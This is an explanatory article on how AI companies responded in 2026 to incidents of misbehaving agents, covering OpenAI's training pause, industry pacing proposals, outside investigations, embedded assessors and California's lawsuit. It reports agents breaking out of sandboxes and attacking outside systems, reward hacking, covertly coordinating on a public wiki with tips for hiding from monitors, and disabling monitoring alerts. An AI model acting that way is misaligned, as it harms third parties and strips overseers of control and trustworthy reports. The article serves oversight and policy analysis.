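Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment failures: the models may have explained away evidence that the internet was real, and they were willing to do harm to solve a narrow task. Mowshowitz thinks the incidents undermine Anthropic's confidence that it would notice a misbehaving model, since the company found its three incidents only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search old records.

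Anthropic also disclosed that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks. By 31 August most RL had resumed, but some environments remained paused pending manual review or a better classifier. The RL pause was probably under way on 14 August, when Anthropic maintained, in Axios' paraphrase, that its most capable models did not need a pause.

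The two companies' pauses differed mainly in scope. OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run, while Anthropic disclosed no similar hold on a large run and concentrated on the environments it considered dangerous.

Anthropic instead looked for bad training tasks before they could shape a model. In February it undid three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze changes to its production RL environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. These measures also took time, although Anthropic did not present them as a slowdown.

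Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible, to test whether bad tasks cause serious misalignment. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports removing tasks that allow cheating, but it doesn't show that doing so is enough, because Anthropic's ordinary models got into real systems in July.

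### The Pacing the Frontier letter

Three weeks before OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a three-paragraph statement. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people could understand or control. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone, and that the tools to slow everyone together do not exist.

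They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that they did not call for a stop or a pause. A person could sign without thinking development was already too fast.

By the end of 28 July, the day it was published, 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 on 2 August. The signatories included:

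- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of its other founders
- Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer
- Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist
- Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer
- John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, who added that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved

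OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language. OpenAI's endorsement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". When OpenAI made the endorsement, it had either begun its two-week RL pause or was about to.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling for a moratorium of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) notes that outsiders led that effort, while people building frontier models led the new one. A six-month period is easy to check but may have little to do with how long the safety work takes. Pacing instead ties the delay to that work, which makes more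 sense if someone has defined the standard and can tell when a company has met it. Otherwise, a company can resume whenever it likes and still call the delay pacing.

Objections also came from inside the industry. On the day the statement came out, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a post against centralised control of AI, although his own chief AI scientist had signed the statement. Others suspected that leading companies wanted to change the rules after losing ground. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, similarly accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture" in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026). He thinks Anthropic is using fear of AI to win rules that only it could easily follow. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and exempt smaller ones. That is a fair answer about start-ups,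 but it doesn't address the concern that slowing everyone at the frontier would tend to preserve the current leaders' positions.

### Verdicts on OpenAI's pause

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide to handling later safety concerns. She thought that companies taking enough time still counts as pacing, even if they do it because they have to. Andrew Freedman of Fathom thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort not to release misaligned models.

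Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause". He wants governments to stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems immediately. On that view, the pause would have failed even if OpenAI's safeguards worked perfectly, because the company used it to prepare for more capable models.

Steven Adler's complaint that the slowdown was ad hoc is harder for OpenAI to answer, because even people who support further development can make it. OpenAI alone decided when to resume. Two weeks may have been a long enough pause for the work that stopped, but outsiders could not confirm that from what the company published.

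The pause set a small but useful precedent. OpenAI showed that a leading company could stop part of its training, announce it and continue to compete, but not that a company would accept a lasting loss of position for safety. The Verge's *OpenAI hit the brakes. Now what?* calls the decision a very public test of whether companies should be willing to step back from the race, but OpenAI restarted too soon for the test to be demanding.

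#### The public offerings

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reasons both for and against slowing down. OpenAI could lose customers through a delay just as investors were comparing the two companies. But another break-in during the sale could do more damage, and a visible safety effort might reassure buyers. Because the offering could explain either decision, it is weak evidence that the pause was insincere.

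In *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) applied the same suspicion to Anthropic. 吕 treated the company's disclosure of Model 2 and several safety failures as a way to tell investors that it was still at the frontier. At the time, the market expected Anthropic to list in October at a valuation of about $2 trillion or more, roughly double the $965 billion of its last funding round. But Axios reported that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about danger, so they at least did not think his warnings were good advertising.

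#### The departures

OpenAI had also lost several people responsible for safety. By 18 August, Axios had listed the departures of Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year; Joshua Achiam, a former head of mission alignment; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. The list alone does not show that they left over safety disagreements.

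Freedman argued that even more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, keeping staff was one of OpenAI's reasons for slowing down. That motive is self-interested, but it also means employees had some power over the company's pace. They have the most power before they resign, and a company that loses many cautious researchers may face less internal pressure the next time. Dan Shipper, who runs the technology company Every, told Axios that OpenAI's researchers had found the problem to be more widespread and longer-lasting than they first thought.

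### What a company loses by stopping alone

Axios describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that everyone slowed down. The table gives one company's outcomes on an invented scale where higher is better. The letter *c* is the harm the company should expect to suffer from racing, through accidents, lawsuits or lost staff.

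| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 − *c* | 2 − *c* |

When *c* is below 1, racing gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is above 2, slowing is better even if the rival races. When *c* is between 1 and 2, the better choice depends on how likely the company thinks its rival is to slow. If that probability is *q*, slowing gives an average of 3*q* and racing gives 2*q* + 2 − *c*, so slowing is better when *q* is greater than 2 − *c*. At *c* = 1.5, slowing is better if the company thinks its rival is more likely than not to slow.

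This helps explain how OpenAI could pause alone only weeks after its chief scientist signed a statement about the pressure not to. The break-in gave the company more to lose by carrying on as before, at least for the riskiest work. Harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face enters *c* only if the company ends up paying for it, which is why legal pressure matters. The table also leaves out how long a pause lasts. A brief pause loses little ground to rivals, but the loss grows as the pause continues.

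At the earlier rate of about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, two weeks without any progress would set a company back about half a point. That is a tenth of the five-point lead that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took over GPT-6 Astra in November. The RL pause probably set OpenAI back less than that, since other work continued. Six months without progress would set a company back seven points, enough for it to fall clearly behind.

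A rival can also gain in ways that don't show up in public scores. Anthropic was using Model 2 for coding and generating data, which both help build later models. An AI commentator known as ChrisGPT told Axios that if others paced themselves and Anthropic did not, Anthropic would "most likely" be first to reach artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work. But Anthropic was pausing some of its own training during the summer, and it did not disclose its reinforcement learning pause until 31 August. OpenAI therefore had less to fear from Anthropic than an observer would have thought on 18 August. If each company had been able to see what the other had stopped, both might have been willing to stop for longer.

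American companies also worry about Chinese ones. On the day Anthropic published its risk report, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which 吕 describes as close to Claude Fable 5 at programming and agent tasks. If only American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have time to catch up. They would gain less from a brief slowdown, and an agreement among only American companies could still reduce the competitive pressure between them.

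When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February, it argued that a careful company that stops may leave the frontier to careless ones. This is plausible if the rivals really are less careful and the pause is long enough for them to take the lead. But every company can make the same argument. In its risk report, Anthropic estimates both the total risk from its models and the extra risk they add given that other companies exist. The second estimate is useful to a company deciding alone, but if every company relies on it, each can conclude that it adds little risk while the total keeps growing.

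### What a joint slowdown would have to verify

Companies would need to agree on what to stop before anyone could check whether they had stopped it. OpenAI's August pause shows how hard this is, because it covered only some kinds of work. OpenAI moved computing power to alignment research and monitoring, so an inspector who only counted busy chips might not have detected the pause. Reinforcement learning runs can also look from outside like a model serving customers, because much of the work in them is inference.

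Inspectors would need records of individual workloads, including the model, the purpose and the amount of computing used. They would also need a way to find jobs that a company had left out of the records or moved to another data centre. Restarting would require a shared standard, because a company that judges its own evidence has the same discretion OpenAI had in August.

Automated research makes the problem harder, because if agents can design better training methods using ordinary inference, a company could stop its large training runs and still end the pause well ahead. The *Pacing the Frontier* signatories asked for tools to pace "automated AI development", which is broader than training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, proposing to halt dangerous advances in capability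 while keeping today's safe applications available. For that to work, inspectors would have to distinguish ordinary uses of a model from its use in building a better one.

Competitors may also hesitate to negotiate because an agreement to limit development could attract an antitrust case, and even an unfounded fear of one might deter them. Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify what safety coordination is allowed, and on 31 August it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing as soon as possible. Governments could help with both the law and the inspections. OpenAI argues in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI, rather than any single laboratory, company or interest group. In August it had set its own pace because no such process existed.

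### From September to December

The calls for coordination became more specific with a letter dated 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). Its signers urged frontier laboratories to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate together and third parties could verify independently. The signers thought AI was advancing too fast to wait for government action, but they did not see the framework as a substitute for it.

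Two days later Pachocki published an essay called *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). He hoped voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". He also wanted the companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them. In the July statement, he and the other signatories had asked only for tools.

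Pachocki also thought the need to build defences was the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Kahn calls this circular, since the proposed answer to dangerous AI is more powerful AI. Companies can reconcile the two positions by developing defensive systems under tight controls and slowing other work. But a model that is good at finding flaws can help people attack them as well as fix them, so a joint agreement with a broad exemption for defence might restrict very little.

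That same week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company could coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other laboratories, but that some competitors might refuse, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. He spoke soon after Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, accused the major laboratories of racing recklessly towards superintelligence. In the reported remarks, Altman did not commit OpenAI to a date, a length or a particular kind of work.

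By mid-September, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported that several AI chief executives had called for a slowdown and that China had dismissed the idea as a "Cold War tactic". China's reaction matters because the July statement asked the US government to support an international effort. If Chinese companies see that effort as a way to hold them back, their American rivals can give the same reason for not slowing down.

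No company appears to have announced a joint slowdown by early December 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released new top models within ten days of one another in November. OpenAI again acted alone when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn, and no rival was bound to do the same.

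## What outsiders could check or compel

Almost everything the public knows about when OpenAI slowed down and when it restarted comes from the company. Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly confirmed that the two-week pause took place. By early December, outside researchers had examined part of the July incident, found another incident that OpenAI had not disclosed, and agreed on terms for working inside the company, and California had sued OpenAI.

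### Which August claims outsiders could confirm

Anyone can check whether OpenAI has published something it promised, but it is very hard to check what was running on its computers. The table sorts OpenAI's main claims and promises from 18 August.

| Claim or promise | Could outsiders confirm it? | Evidence by early December |
|---|---|---|
| A technical report on the July incident | Yes | OpenAI published it on 26 August |
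| A post on the new monitoring system | Yes | OpenAI published it about ten weeks later |
| A revised Preparedness Framework | Yes | No new version has appeared |
| Work with outside organisations | Yes | OpenAI announced four agreements in November |
| Astra may have Critical hacking ability | In part | Irregular ran its own tests, but OpenAI decided the rating |
| Monitoring covers all RL and evaluations with tools, for models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above | In part | METR has stress-tested a monitor, but no outsider has published a count of the jobs covered |
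| RL stopped for two weeks on the newest models meant for release | No | OpenAI's statements |
| The largest RL run and many Astra workloads were on hold | No | OpenAI's statements |
| Alerts arrive within 30 minutes, and staff pause work unless they can rule out a real problem | No | OpenAI's statements |
| The largest run would wait for more evidence of alignment | No | OpenAI announced the restart without publishing evidence about that run |

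Outsiders could not confirm any of the pauses. OpenAI repeated its account in a policy newsletter the same week, and its executives later said work was still restricted, but neither is independent confirmation.

There are still good reasons to believe that the pause happened. Many employees would have known if it hadn't, and some were talking to reporters by early September. Inventing a training pause shortly before selling shares to the public would also invite lawsuits. These reasons are weaker evidence about the details, because OpenAI could have paused only a few runs and still described the pause truthfully. Its records of which jobs ran in July and August would settle most of this, and an auditor could read them without OpenAI having to publish them.

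Monitoring is harder to check, because OpenAI could be sincere and still be wrong. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that it had discovered agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Requiring a monitor for every job does little good if the agent can turn it off, so outsiders would need to test the monitoring system as well as count the jobs it covers.

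### The terms METR and Redwood accepted

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who investigated the break-in, examined OpenAI more closely than any other outsiders did that summer. They had planned to spend two days on site, from 29 to 31 July. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August, after they had raised questions about how it put the data together, and on 15 and 16 August, to give them a fuller set of transcripts. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

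OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July onwards. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators therefore had no remit to check the pauses, and their last visit ended two days before OpenAI announced the slowdown.

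METR was free to describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the models' raw reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase some of the more than one hundred passages in its private report. OpenAI's feedback also led to changes in structure, emphasis and tone. METR states at the front of the public report that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes it.

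Critics thought these terms ruled out a truly independent investigation. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the work to a plane crash inquiry in which someone had already destroyed the wreckage and investigators had days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger of the University of Montreal objected to METR's relationship with OpenAI, because METR's access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and METR wanted to keep it. He called for dozens of investigators who had no ties to the company and were given as much time and access as they needed.

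In a 9 September letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. The formal scope was 18 days, but nearly all of the transcripts did come from one week.

METR concedes part of Krueger's point. It writes that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that the investigators knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although METR stands by its conclusions. It also praises OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data when asked.

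The investigators seem to have been independent within the agreed scope. They contradicted OpenAI's explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and they reported altered output in transcripts OpenAI had given them. The narrow scope was the bigger problem, because OpenAI's agents had also been misbehaving outside it.

### The German wiki

On 4 September, the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, reported that AI agents had taken over DseWiki, a German programming wiki, and used it as a message board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were doing web research tasks and were supposed to have read-only access to most websites, but the wiki's old software let them edit pages. They shared answers,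 ways to cheat and tips for hiding their behaviour from human monitors.

*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises the timeline. Agents began posting links on DseWiki on 24 May, and a moderator removed the links on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they created backups with names starting with ZZZ. Activity stopped on 22 June, then briefly resumed on 1 and 2 July.

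Some OpenAI staff probably knew about the agents in June. Nolan reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from people or systems linked to OpenAI, which Nightingale took to mean that employees had found the agents and shut them down. Reuters, as quoted by Willison, reported that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before it became public. Four people told Reuters that investigators who wanted to look into a broader pattern met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident, which leaves open whether anyone else did.

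OpenAI acknowledged the episode on 5 September and agreed that such incidents needed more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). It did not say when it had learned of the agents' activity. It argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing misalignment and that this case was similar to ones it had already disclosed. The first argument is fair, and OpenAI published its own reporting framework eleven days later. The second is weak, because a similar incident on someone else's website was evidence that the July behaviour was not a one-off.

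Independent researchers then found traces of the agents on other sites. Fortune (2026) counted 12 more, although the researchers inferred from the traces that the agents were OpenAI's.

Nightingale could discover the wiki incident because the agents left thousands of messages on a public website. If OpenAI had quietly continued a training run during the August pause, outsiders would have had nothing comparable to find.

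### The embedded assessors

On 12 September, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that ten days later the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before assessors publish them. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

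| Assessor | Subject | Time or access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers working inside OpenAI with Goodfire's own tools | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |
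| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date; a second assessment, of monitoring, has preliminary agreement | Saved versions of the model, training and test records, and monitoring records for that run | Under the programme's general terms |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models | One report, with no results on internal-only models |

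The agreements give assessors some protection against undisclosed censorship. Apollo and Transluce can both tell readers when restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research (2026) calls this right an essential part of the deal in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose OpenAI's refusal to confirm something, according to the terms Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

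Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, says Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes to that committee.

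The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. IM1, which drove most of the July attack, was an internal-only model. If Transluce found the same behaviour in another one, it could warn the board's committee but not the public.

Altman had promised more than this. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which will discourage anyone who wants to report a problem without the company knowing.

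OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to staff who were not on the list. Apollo had set a higher standard seven weeks before the announcement, when it argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers need access equivalent to an employee's. Its reason was that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems that arose earlier in development, as in the Hugging Face incident. The pilot does let Apollo examine models during training, which is an improvement on testing them just before release.

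Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

#### Whether they cover the August commitments

None of the published scopes includes checking whether OpenAI paused training, for how long, or whether it met its own conditions for restarting. METR's assessment comes closest. In August OpenAI was holding back its "largest planned" RL run, and METR is to examine the largest RL run to date. These may be the same run, but OpenAI's description of METR's task does not give the run's dates. If they are the same, METR could find misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed. That would help show, months after the decision to restart, whether OpenAI had enough evidence of alignment at the time.

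METR's planned second assessment and part of Apollo's work should show how well OpenAI's monitors detect misbehaviour. Neither would necessarily show that OpenAI monitors every job it promised to monitor. A monitor can pass a demanding test and still be missing from some jobs, as happened with the ExploitGym runs in July.

### What legislators and regulators could do

Individual members of Congress could question OpenAI but could not force it to answer. On 10 August, Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action, but a subpoena normally needs the support of a committee or its chair. Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan wrote to OpenAI after the break-in to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company had refused to answer, and he promised hearings if Democrats won the House in November.

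In a follow-up letter, Representative Casar's office complained that OpenAI had not released the logs the members had asked for. The company had instead pointed them to its own publications, its Black Hat talk, and METR and Redwood's investigation, which was much narrower in scope than the members' request.

A coalition of state attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, also demanded information. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania office's announcement, says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but the model was never meant to leave the company. The mistake matters for legislators writing new rules, because a rule that applies only when a company releases a model would not have covered the July test.

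#### Reporting laws and SB 53

Nolan explains that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki but would not say when, so the public cannot tell whether the company met the deadline. No US law required a similar report. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not cover these events.

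The week it announced the slowdown, OpenAI proposed tightening one of those laws, California's SB 53 on frontier AI safety. The changes would require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and would strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had just announced both measures for itself, so the proposal would extend them to its competitors and give the state grounds to act if any company dropped them. OpenAI's brief summary, which does not list every proposed change, mentions no duty to report a pause or justify a restart.

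The proposed AI Kill Switch Act is named after a stronger power, shutting a system down. Officials can use that power in time only if they know something is wrong. In July, even OpenAI did not realise its agents were attacking Hugging Face until the attack was over.

#### The federal government

Federal officials had more practical influence than the members of Congress who wrote letters, although federal review of new models was voluntary. OpenAI had limited the June preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's direction, and in August it voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay Astra. Both cases concerned releases, and the government can see for itself whether a company has released a model as agreed. To check a training pause, officials would have to rely on whatever records OpenAI chose to show them.

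By November OpenAI was presenting its embedded assessments as part of meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz thinks that is plausible, but he notes that the company did not mention Altman's stronger promise from September.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced the embedded assessors, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His office had announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th.

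The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without enough safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. It calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to or attacked other systems, including foreign government databases holding sensitive health information.

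According to the state, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If those figures are right, the public knew of at most about a third of them. The incidents may range from minor to serious, and the California Attorney General complains that OpenAI refused to give details of the full set. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

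The state writes in its complaint that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. That fits poorly with the chronology in OpenAI's technical report, in which the company's own alert led staff to begin stopping the test the day before the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. It wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger. It also seeks restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

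The size of those penalties depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, about the value of the free computing credits METR used in its investigation. If it counted each person OpenAI had misled, and there were a million of them, the total would be $5 billion. Even if the penalty were small, the court could also issue an order on how OpenAI tests its models. Breaking that order would have legal consequences that breaking a promise in a blog post may not.

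OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Boone reports that he also cited OpenAI's technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour, and promised to keep working with the attorney general. Anthropic and Meta had reported similar incidents, which may help OpenAI argue that the problem is hard to prevent. Those incidents do not address the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

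The opening paragraphs of the complaint do not mention the August slowdown, and neither do Boone's or Xinhua's reports on the case. OpenAI could present the pauses as evidence that it was already dealing with the danger, but the state could reply that a company able to stop work in August could also have stopped it after the June alert. If the case goes ahead, the state can use discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, to ask for internal records of which training runs stopped and when.
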